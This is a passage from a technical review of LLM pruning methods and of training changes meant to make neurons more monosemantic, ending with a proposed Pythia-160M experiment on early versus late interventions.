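Kong and colleagues designed these methods with entangled neurons in mind, but they could also work for other reasons. To check, the researchers took the 1% of neurons with the highest MD in the second W_gate matrix of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much of their MD survived pruning. Wisp+ preserved it best, especially at high sparsity. Wisp and a variant that pairs each input with its nearest neighbour both did about as well as Wanda.

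This makes it unlikely that Wisp lowers perplexity by helping entangled neurons separate similar inputs. Comparing Wisp with Wisp+ then gives a rough idea of how much of the gain requires treating neurons individually. All perplexities here are at 65% sparsity:

| Model | Wanda | Wisp | Wisp+ | Share of Wisp+'s gain that Wisp already achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.81 | 14.61 | 13.17 | 74% |
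| Llama 2 70B | 5.89 | 5.60 | 5.44 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.48 | 34.90 | 30.09 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.83 | 9.25 | 9.01 | 71% |

In three of these models, most of the gain comes from centring the inputs. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception. It is also the model in which Kong and colleagues measured MD, so the MD result may not hold for the others. Whisper uses the same Hessian for all neurons in a layer, so none of its advantage over SparseGPT comes from choosing pairs for individual neurons.

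Centring also predates the research on entangled neurons. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* that many inputs to LLaMA's layers barely vary from one text sample to another. A layer doesn't need such an input if a constant replaces its average contribution. Their method, FLAP, removes whole columns of a weight matrix along with the corresponding inputs. It scores each column by the variance of its input times the sum of the column's squared weights. Squaring the centred Wisp scores and adding them up over all neurons gives essentially the same score.

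FLAP also adds the missing constant to the layer's output. In the two-token example, adding 10 to the outputs 4 and 2 restores the original 14 and 12. Wisp and Whisper don't add this constant, although doing so would remove the error in the average with almost no extra computation.

At 50% sparsity, FLAP gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 31.8, compared with 366 for a version of Wanda that removes whole columns. FLAP also adds constants and lets the sparsity vary between layers, so its pruning score alone doesn't account for the difference. But its success suggests that removing nearly constant inputs is a good strategy whether or not a layer has entangled neurons.

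Some of the evidence does point to entanglement. Kong and colleagues applied Wisp+ to a growing share of the neurons in Llama 2 7B, starting with those with the highest MD, and used Wisp for the rest. Perplexity fell fastest at the start, so Wisp+ helps most with the most entangled neurons. But perplexity kept falling as they added ordinary neurons, and only the 20% with the lowest MD made little difference. Pairing inputs with their nearest neighbours also lowered Wisp's perplexity at 65% sparsity from 14.61 to 14.14, so differences between similar inputs seem to matter somewhat more than differences between random ones.

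The MD result is weaker support than it looks, because Wisp+ selects pairs by essentially the same ratio that MD averages, so it should preserve MD better almost by design.

The gains also don't closely follow where entangled neurons occur. The W_gate and W_up matrices both contain them, but when Kong and colleagues pruned each type alone to 2:4 sparsity, replacing Wanda with Wisp+ lowered perplexity from 5.84 to 5.72 for W_gate and made almost no difference for W_up (5.576 and 5.572). When they pruned both together, Wisp+ gave a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, so the choice of method for W_up may matter more when other matrices in the block are also pruned.

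Centring probably accounts for most of the improvement in Llama 2, and better treatment of individual neurons for a smaller part. One could test this more directly by applying Wisp+ to only the top 3% of neurons by MD in one run and to a random 3% in another, with Wisp for the rest.

### What a change to training has to beat

Pruning methods can reduce some of the damage after training, whatever the exact reason. A change to pretraining meant to make a model easier to prune therefore has to do better than these methods, which take little compute. On one H100 GPU, pruning Llama 2 7B takes 49 seconds with Wanda, 144 seconds with Wisp+ and 374 seconds with Whisper.

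Slower one-shot methods are stronger baselines. ALPS, which searches longer for a good set of weights to keep, reached a perplexity of 8.24 on Llama 2 7B at 65% sparsity. Whisper's Hessian lowered that by 0.30, to 7.94, compared with a reduction of 1.18 for SparseGPT, so a better search already avoids some of the errors that this Hessian prevents.

A little training after or during pruning helps much more at high sparsity. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, start from a finished model and remove its weights in 32 stages. Between stages, they train a small share of the surviving weights to predict text, and they use the gradients from this training to decide which weights to remove next. Their method, ETAPS, has no special rule for entangled neurons. These are their perplexities for Llama 2 7B, which scores 5.47 unpruned in their tests:

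| Method | 70% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 77.08 | 2,226 | 6,477 |
| SparseGPT | 27.77 | 119.4 | 1,369 |
| ALPS | 18.88 | 48.20 | 232.2 |
| ETAPS | 10.99 | 14.17 | 20.98 |

The order of pruning and training matters less than whether any training happens. Pruning with Wanda to 90% in one step and then fine-tuning all the remaining weights gave 31.27, worse than ETAPS but far better than 6,477. ETAPS needs about 67 million tokens, as many as a Pythia model processes in 32 training steps. A model ruined by one-shot pruning can therefore recover much of its ability to predict text with very little further training.

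These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Kong and colleagues, who report 15.89 for SparseGPT at 70% sparsity instead of 27.77. They calibrated on training text from WikiText-2, the same source as the test text, which probably makes the one-shot methods look better than they are. A fair test of a change to pretraining would use the same calibration text and pruning method for the modified and the ordinary model.

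The choice of pruning method can decide whether a modified training run appears to help. Suppose the modified model scores 13.5 at 65% sparsity with Wanda. That is much better than the ordinary model's 18.81 with Wanda, but slightly worse than the 13.17 the ordinary model reaches with Wisp+. Wisp+ might improve the modified model too, or the modified training might already provide the same gain. Pruning both models with Wanda, Whisper and a method that includes some training would show whether the advantage holds across methods. The unpruned models also need comparing, because a model that starts out worse can lose less from pruning and still score worse afterwards.

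## Changing training to get more interpretable neurons

Pruning methods work around the structure of a finished model. Researchers have also tried to change that structure by altering how a network trains, usually to make its neurons or features easier to interpret. Some of these changes add almost no compute to training, while others require hundreds of times as much.

### Starting with negative biases

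In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger made neurons more monosemantic mainly by changing the values at which training starts. Their toy network receives 512 features, randomly compressed into 64 numbers, and has to recover them. It computes

h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

where x is the compressed input and b contains one bias per neuron. The standard version has 1,024 neurons, two for every feature. Each feature is present on 1 in 64 inputs, so an average input contains eight.

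The researchers input one feature at a time and scored each neuron by dividing its strongest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to four features scores 0.25. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. Much of the polysemanticity in the other networks was therefore unnecessary for good performance.

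The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias removes interference, as in the earlier pentagon arrangement. Suppose a neuron's weights match the direction of feature 1. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.125, so each of the other 511 features also gives the neuron a small input, which is positive about half the time.

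| Bias | Response to feature 1 | Sum of responses to the other features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | About 25 | 0.04 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer can double the neuron's output to make up for what the bias subtracts.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1. At that value no neuron activates, so the gradient is zero and training can't begin. They applied a small weight decay (a steady pull towards zero) to the biases alone, which raised them slowly until some neurons activated and ordinary training could start. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the result would be a minimum of the ordinary loss.

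Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. A penalty on the neurons' activations (L1 regularization) produced similar numbers of monosemantic neurons but hurt performance when too strong. The bias method also worked with GELU, but only when the biases started close to −1.

Some polysemantic neurons remained. The standard networks had 65, about as many as the input has dimensions, and these neurons mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

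The method works best when neurons are plentiful. With more than 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones, but with 256 to 512 neurons their loss was slightly higher. Adding neurons beyond the number of features barely improved the loss, though it kept increasing the number of monosemantic neurons. Doubling the layer's width also doubles its weights and the compute it needs. The researchers tried to save compute by removing connections at random, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better with the same compute. A language model probably has far more features than neurons, so giving each feature its own neuron could take a great deal of compute.

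The speed of the bias decay also mattered. When features were very rare, the biases drifted back towards zero before the network had learned much, and it ended up less monosemantic. On the harder task of computing absolute differences, negative starting biases worked only with slower decay or a higher learning rate.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a language model's MLP blocks. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax:

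SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the pre-activations into positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest pre-activations getting most of the total. A feature that uses a single neuron therefore keeps more of its strength than one spread over several.

SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers removed this cost by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Unfortunately, LayerNorm can also undo part of the intended effect. These two made-up inputs both start with length 2:

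| Pre-activations | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After LayerNorm | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | 1.42 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |

SoLU leaves a feature on one neuron more than twice as strong as a feature spread across several. LayerNorm then makes them equally strong again, so later layers can still use features in superposition. Someone who looks only at the SoLU outputs could easily miss the spread-out features because their activations are small.

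To check for this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check on one neuron, and he knew which examples came from which stage. Still, performance recovered when the model could use superposition again, which Elhage and colleagues regard as evidence that superposition helps the model.

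Evaluators looked at about 20 text snippets per neuron for a minute or two, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in SoLU models. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons tested from each model, that difference of about five neurons could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the SoLU models' extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU doesn't account for the whole improvement.

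The models with LayerNorm performed about as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training was less than 1% slower. But the researchers later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability, because it uses only a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron can be monosemantic when it activates strongly but still mix features when it activates weakly. This problem is especially serious for SoLU, which reduces the activations of features spread over several neurons.

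### Training with very few connections

If a neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to train small transformers on Python code. After every optimizer step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

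They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with all other components fixed at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

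Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given width, more sparsity gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

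Some polysemantic components also remained, especially in circuits for more complex tasks. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even in these models, or that the models are still too narrow to avoid it.

Another experiment tested whether a sparse model could help explain an existing dense one. The sparse model was trained together with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. In the sparse model, a component represents the type of quotation mark. Changing that component and translating the change into the dense model's activations made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. This approach leaves the dense model's training unchanged, but the results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks.

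*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It examines a sparse coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in the dense ones. The two models trained on stories give the fairer comparison, because Pythia-70M also differs from the sparse models in its training text.

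### Weight decay as a control on superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control how many features a toy network represents. Their network resembles the earlier toy model with too few dimensions, but some features occur much more often than others. At each step, they change the direction Wᵢ of feature i by

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ

in addition to the usual gradient update. Here η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the decay. They also tried negative values of γ, for which they use a different rule that pushes each direction towards length 1.

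A feature counts as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2. A network with 1,000 features and 50 dimensions represents roughly 50 features with strong weight decay, and nearly all 1,000 with weak or negative decay. This is likely because the gradient from the reconstruction error is proportional to how often a feature occurs. Weight decay shrinks common and rare features at the same rate, so strong decay removes the rare ones.

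Networks with little superposition leave out some features, and their loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of those features. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and most of the loss comes from interference between them. The average squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/m, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss unless feature frequencies are very uneven. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

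Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four families of language models, including Pythia. The squared overlaps between rows of the readout matrix fell roughly as 1/m, and so did the part of the loss that depends on model size. They suggest that encouraging superposition could help smaller models match larger ones, whereas someone trying to make neurons monosemantic would want to discourage it.

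We can infer little about MLP neurons from the language model evidence because it comes from the readout, which has tens of thousands of rows but at most a few thousand dimensions, so its rows have to overlap. Liu and colleagues didn't vary weight decay in language model training, and they note that language models reach strong superposition without the negative decay used in the toy model. Weight decay may therefore be a much weaker control in practice.

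### Should training inhibit monosemantic neurons?

Other researchers want fewer monosemantic neurons because they think such neurons hold large models back. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) disabled neurons that respond to French in three Pythia models. The loss on French text rose less in larger models, which the researchers took as a hint that good performance depends less on monosemantic neurons as models grow.

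They find these neurons during training by scoring each output z of a neuron as

(z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier outputs. A high score means that the output is unusual for that neuron.

Simply replacing a high output with the average can make the neuron more monosemantic. Suppose a neuron usually outputs 1 but outputs 5 for cats. The method passes 1 to the next layer. If the gradient update would raise that value to 1.5, one obvious implementation raises the underlying output from 5 to 5.5. Wang and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the gradient, so the output falls to 4.5. The next layer still receives the average, so it must learn to recognize cats from other neurons.

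Inhibiting one neuron at a time during fine-tuning raised BERT's average score on a set of language tests from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 with tuned settings. The gains on image recognition were at most 0.3 percentage points.

The score doesn't really measure monosemanticity, because it ignores what the inputs that cause unusual outputs have in common. If a neuron outputs 10 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, each output of 10 scores 49. The score is the same whether that 2% is all French or half French and half Python code. The method may therefore be reducing rare, strong activations whether or not the neurons are monosemantic.

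Starting the inhibition during pretraining creates another problem. The method relies on high outputs reflecting what a neuron has learned, but early in training they could be errors. To address this, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, replaced the old technique with a form of regularization. They also measure the "false killing rate", the share of inhibited outputs that come from inputs without the feature the neuron responds to most. They report that the new method is effective and efficient for pretraining Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

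Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue for the opposite approach in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. They measured monosemanticity from neurons' weights and biases and found no consistent relationship with model size. Pythia-410M scored higher than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B scored lower than Pythia-1.4B. In one GPT-2 model, preference tuning (training a finished model to give the answers people prefer) increased monosemanticity in the early layers.

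They then preference-tuned Llama 2 7B with an added penalty that makes its activations for different inputs less similar. The tuned model separated preferred from rejected answers more clearly. But making activations less similar doesn't necessarily make neurons more monosemantic. Rotating all the activations in a layer can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones without changing how similar the activations are.

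Both groups could be right about performance without having shown much about monosemanticity, because they use different indirect measures of it and mostly study different stages of training. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also calls the question unsettled. Neither group's measure identifies entangled neurons well. Wang and colleagues' score, like kurtosis, picks out extreme outputs, and kurtosis predicted WD poorly in Llama.

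### Penalizing overlap between features

Some training penalties act on estimated features instead of a model's own neurons. Foote tried training a sparse autoencoder with a penalty based on neuron embeddings, which record which parts of an input activated a neuron. The method keeps a running average of the inputs that activated each of the autoencoder's neurons. When a neuron activates again, the penalty grows with the distance between the embedding of the new input and that of the average. A neuron that responds to several different things therefore receives a larger penalty.

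He tested it on an autoencoder with 512 neurons, fitted to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits:

| Measure | Standard autoencoder | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Share of neurons active | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy lost when the network uses the reconstruction | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

The penalty increased monosemanticity by Foote's measure and left far fewer neurons that never activate, but it tripled the loss of accuracy. The digit network had finished training before he fitted the autoencoder, so the experiment doesn't show what such a penalty would do to a language model during pretraining.

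Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, changed the language model as well. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features and a penalty on the squared overlap between feature directions. They then froze those directions, inserted the autoencoder into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics problems. The model had to adapt because all information at that point now passed through the autoencoder, which had only 20 features active at a time.

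A stronger penalty reduced overlap without any clear loss of accuracy on grade-school maths problems. The comparison model also had an autoencoder and the same fine-tuning, so the result shows the effect of the penalty but doesn't measure any accuracy lost by inserting an autoencoder. In one example, the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then wrote about "Aquaman" and still got the sum right.

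The features remain in superposition because there are far more of them than dimensions and their average squared overlap can't fall below about 1/m. The penalty can only spread their directions more evenly. But Miller and colleagues show that a model can adapt to a new arrangement of features after pretraining, at least in one layer and on one kind of task.

### Do early changes last?

In most of these experiments, the change to training stays in place until the end, so they can't show whether the effects of an early change would last through the rest of training.

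| Change | Source | When it applies | Ordinary training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative starting biases | Jermyn and colleagues | From step 0, with bias decay in the first half | Yes, the second half |
| Softmax linear units | Elhage and colleagues | Throughout | No |
| Sparse weights | Gao and colleagues | Phased in over the first 50% to 80%, then kept | No |
| Weight decay | Liu and colleagues | Throughout | No |
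| Inhibiting monosemantic neurons in BERT | Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No |
| Inhibiting them in a rain-forecasting model | Wang and colleagues | Pretraining in one run, fine-tuning in others | Yes, after pretraining |
| Less similar activations | Yan and colleagues | Preference tuning | No |
| Less overlap between features | Miller and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No |
| Neuron-embedding penalty | Foote | Throughout the autoencoder's training | No |

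The experiments with negative biases are the best evidence that an early change can last. The toy networks stayed highly monosemantic after the bias decay ended, even some whose loss was slightly higher than that of ordinary networks. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that monosemantic and polysemantic networks sit in separate valleys of the loss, so training can't easily move from one to the other. This fits the earlier toy network that stayed at a pentagon when a hexagon would have been better.

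*Learning from Emergence* is the only one of these studies that compares making the same change early and late in training. It uses a small model that forecasts rain from radar images. Wang and colleagues pretrained the model for 20,000 steps and fine-tuned it for 2,000. The table shows a weighted squared error, where lower is better.

| When they inhibited neurons | Error after pretraining | Error after fine-tuning |
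|---|---|---|
| Never | 311.54 | 309.96 |
| Pretraining only | 306.67 | 305.96 |
| Fine-tuning only, default settings | 311.54 | 309.94 |
| Fine-tuning only, tuned settings | 311.54 | 298.16 |

They compare the second and third rows and conclude that the method works better in pretraining. But the early version had ten times as many steps to take effect. Late inhibition with tuned settings also did much better than the early version, for which they report no similar tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether inhibition works better early or late.

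The early advantage over the unmodified model also shrank during ordinary fine-tuning, from 4.87 to 4.00 on this measure and from 3.27 to 1.85 on a measure of absolute error. The comparison covers only forecasting errors, so it's unclear whether the monosemantic neurons came back.

The other experiments suggest that the pressure towards superposition continues throughout training. SoLU models seem to have used superposition again once LayerNorm made it possible. In the sparse transformers, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger, even though the limit on nonzero weights stayed in place.

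The sparse transformers also give good reason to doubt that structure is fixed early. Their training starts dense, and the share of weights allowed to be nonzero usually falls linearly over the first half of training. About 90% of the weights can still be nonzero 5% of the way through, and about 10% can at 45%. Most of this restriction came long after Pythia's entangled neurons become visible, but the models still ended up with small circuits. A late change can therefore reorganize a network if it is strong enough and stays in place.

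Whether a brief early change lasts probably depends on how much superposition lowers the loss. If a more monosemantic solution has the same loss, as is roughly the case in the toy networks with more neurons than features, later training is unlikely to move the model away from it. If superposition gives a lower loss, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, ordinary training will tend to restore it unless something prevents that. Language models are probably closer to the second case because they have so many features to represent.

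A short early window could also miss many features. In the toy networks, the negative biases had to last until the networks had learned the features, and in Pythia many of the more complex features form only after step 10,000. A change limited to the first 5,000 steps would end before those features form, and ordinary training could then undo it over the remaining 96.5% of the run, compared with half of the run in the toy networks.

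## Pruning during training and testing an early intervention

Researchers can also prune a network during training. Experiments on the best time to do this give some idea of how early a network's important connections settle, although most measure the result by loss or accuracy. Nobody has tested whether a brief early change to pretraining affects entangled neurons or later pruning in a Pythia-like model, so the second half of this section proposes a test.

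### Early results from image networks

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. To look for one, researchers train the whole network, remove the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and train again. This worked in small image networks but failed in larger ones. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) found that it works in larger networks after "rewinding" the remaining weights to their values from shortly after the start of training.

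To explain the timing, they tested when the outcome of training stops depending on the order of the data. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order. They then mixed the two copies' weights in varying proportions, (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂, and measured the error of each mixture. They called the network stable at step k if every mixture's error was less than 2 percentage points above the two copies' average error.

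| Network | Whole network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% of training | 1.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 5.5% |

The pruned subnetworks reached full accuracy only when rewound to about the point where they became stable, or later. When Frankle and colleagues rewound ResNet-50's subnetwork to step 0, it lost 2.4 points of accuracy.

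These results don't show that one can prune at 1% or 5% of training, because the procedure chooses which weights to keep after training has finished. Also, a network that reaches the same solution whatever the order of its data could still reach a different one after other changes, such as a different learning rate or an added penalty.

You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Drawing early-bird tickets*, showed that one can sometimes choose the subnetwork early too. They removed whole channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) at different points in a run of 160 epochs, then retrained what was left. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 on a set of small images after they removed half of its channels:

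| Learning rate while choosing | Chosen at epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.1% | 71.1% | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Ten times lower at the start | 66.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 69.7% |

With the normal learning rate, the early choices were slightly better than the one made at the end, but with the lower rate they were clearly worse. How early the important channels can be identified therefore depends on the training settings.

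To find this point without finishing the run, You and colleagues marked each channel as kept (1) or removed (0) at every epoch and counted how many marks changed between epochs. The marks changed rapidly for about ten epochs and hardly at all after epoch 80. One could similarly compare which weights Wanda would remove at each Pythia checkpoint and see whether the choice settles at about the same time as WD.

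### When to prune a language model

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, searched for the best time to prune language models during pretraining. Their runs have three phases. The model first trains with all its weights. The training code then removes a fixed fraction of the remaining weights every 100 steps, smallest first. Finally, the sparse model continues training with the same set of surviving connections.

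They tried ten ways of dividing the compute between these phases in models with 162 million parameters, at four levels of sparsity (20% to 80%) and two training lengths. Starting to prune after 25% of the compute and stopping after 75% gave the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it. When they kept the length of the pruning phase fixed, starting at 25% beat starting at 0% or 50% in seven of eight cases.

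These percentages refer to compute, and a step takes more compute while the model is dense. At 80% final sparsity, pruning that starts after the first quarter of the compute starts only about 10% of the way through the training steps and ends about halfway through them. On Pythia's schedule, it would run from about step 14,000 to step 72,000. Entangled neurons already stand out in Pythia-1.4B by step 5,000, so the best schedule in this search would begin pruning after they form. But the search included no starting point between 0% and 25% of the compute, so starting at step 2,000 or 5,000 might work just as well.

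Jin and colleagues also found a simple rule for predicting the final loss:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E

N̄ is the average number of weights over the run, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. For ordinary training, where the number of weights never changes, this is a standard scaling law. With the best schedule at 80% sparsity, a model has on average 40% of its original weights and ends with 20%, so it should match a dense model twice its final size trained on the same number of tokens. Across 30 runs, the rule's predictions were off by 0.016 on average.

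The rule is less informative about the first few percent of training. It assumes a steady relationship between loss and compute, but this relationship changed after about 2.6% of the steps in the group's 410-million-parameter runs. The savings are also theoretical for now, because the code multiplied the removed weights by zero instead of skipping them. The 80% sparse runs could therefore need up to five times the compute that the researchers counted.

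Pruning late in pretraining can work too. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its weights, and trained it on 50 billion more. For comparison, they trained models of the smaller size from random weights on all 250 billion tokens.

| What they removed | Perplexity, pruned after 200 billion tokens | Perplexity, small from the start |
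|---|---|---|
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 8.37 | 8.57 |
| Two of every four weights (Wanda) | 9.15 | 8.60 |
| Whole layers | 9.41 | 9.01 |

In these examples, late pruning did better than training a small model from the start when the method could remove any individual weight, and worse when it had to follow a fixed pattern or remove whole layers. But late pruning also did better with some methods that remove larger parts. With FLAP, the late-pruned model reached a perplexity of 7.97, compared with 8.82 for the model that was small from the start. These advantages are partly due to compute. Both approaches used the same number of tokens, but the pruned models started larger and so needed about 60% more compute in total, counting six operations per nonzero weight per token.

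These pruning studies show that the timing of pruning affects the quality of the final model. None of them reports WD or a polysemanticity score, so they don't show whether entangled neurons form differently when a network is pruned during training.

### Early changes with lasting effects

Two recent studies changed only the beginning of training and found effects at the end. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the learning rate of the query and key matrices to a quarter of its normal value in the upper half of the layers of a 270-million-parameter model. These matrices determine which tokens attention focuses on. The change ended between 3% and 12% of the way through training, once the lower layers had learned to find earlier copies of a token.

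Across three pairs of runs, this intervention lowered the final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30. The finished model also relied less on the same matrices. Disabling them at the end of training raised perplexity by only 17, compared with 146 in the ordinary model. Halving the learning rate of the whole model raised perplexity to 31.42, so slower learning in general doesn't explain the benefit.

However, the runs used only 2.5 billion tokens, as many as Pythia processes in 1,200 steps, so the effect had little time to fade. The benefit also depended on the architecture. It nearly disappeared (0.02) in a Llama-style model, mainly because that model's MLP blocks are gated, unlike Pythia's.

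In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, replaced its vocabulary, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They compared it with a model trained only on the text and two that started with other symbolic data, and pruned all four with Wanda.

| First stage of training | Final perplexity | Accuracy before pruning | Relative loss of accuracy at 40% sparsity |
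|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Formal logic | 11.074 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The model that started with brackets and the one that started with logic reached the same perplexity, but the logic model lost much less accuracy when pruned. So two models with equal loss may not be equally easy to prune. The logic model's activity also varied along fewer directions, and this difference lasted through the 100 billion tokens of text.

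These results are tentative because each condition had only one full run. The accuracy figures come from 17 tasks, which Cheng and colleagues selected because at least one of the models with a symbolic first stage reached 80% on them, and this favours those models over the ordinary one. The logic model also matched the unpruned ordinary model at about 33% sparsity, but it started ten points ahead, so it could lose accuracy and still match. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure WD. They also didn't try inserting the logic data later, so the result may not depend on that data coming first.

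*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) gives a hint of how such effects could last. After training a model on nested brackets, the researchers identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for that task. Once the model had also trained on ordinary text, these heads still performed better than the other half or a random selection, so language training had reused the early structure instead of replacing it.

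### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal, and no one has published results from it. It would train Pythia-160M in four ways:

| Arm | Steps with the change | Ordinary steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – |
| Early | 0 to 5,000 | 138,000 |
| Late | 25,000 to 30,000 | 113,000 |
| Throughout | 0 to 143,000 | 0 |

The late window starts at step 25,000 because entangled neurons are clearly distinct in most Pythia models by then. A much later start would make the comparison unfair, because the learning rate falls during training and the same change would have less effect. With Pythia's warm-up and a cosine decay to a tenth of the maximum learning rate, the early window is equivalent to about 4,300 steps at the maximum rate and the late window to about 4,600.

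This design could test any training change meant to make neurons more interpretable, as long as the change can be switched on and off. A simple first candidate is to cut the learning rate of the W_up matrices to a quarter, as Zhu and colleagues did for queries and keys. This adds no compute and doesn't target WD directly. Penalizing WD itself would be a poor choice, because a lower WD would then show only that the penalty worked.

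For each random seed, all four arms should start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order. Small differences can still grow. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a random change of size 10⁻⁵ to the weights of a small model and continued training on identical batches. When they made the change at step 2,000, the two copies' top next-token predictions differed 27% of the time after another 1,000 steps. When they made it at step 4,000, the predictions differed at most 1.5% of the time. The loss barely differed in either case, and the most sensitive step ranged from 1,500 to 3,500 across three seeds.

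An early change could therefore produce a noticeably different model just because it came at a sensitive time. A fifth run per seed, with only a tiny random perturbation at step 0, would show how much WD and pruning results vary for this reason. Runs that branch from a shared checkpoint also need a copy of the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, because Liu and colleagues found that disturbing these averages has about as much effect as disturbing the weights. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), which prunes attention heads partway through pretraining, also keeps these averages for the remaining weights.

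With more seeds, the test can detect smaller effects. In a paired t-test at the usual 5% level, the average difference between two arms must exceed 2.5 standard deviations of the paired differences with three seeds, but only 1.2 with five. Three seeds were enough for Zhu and colleagues, whose average improvement was more than six standard deviations, but an effect on WD or pruning could easily be less consistent.

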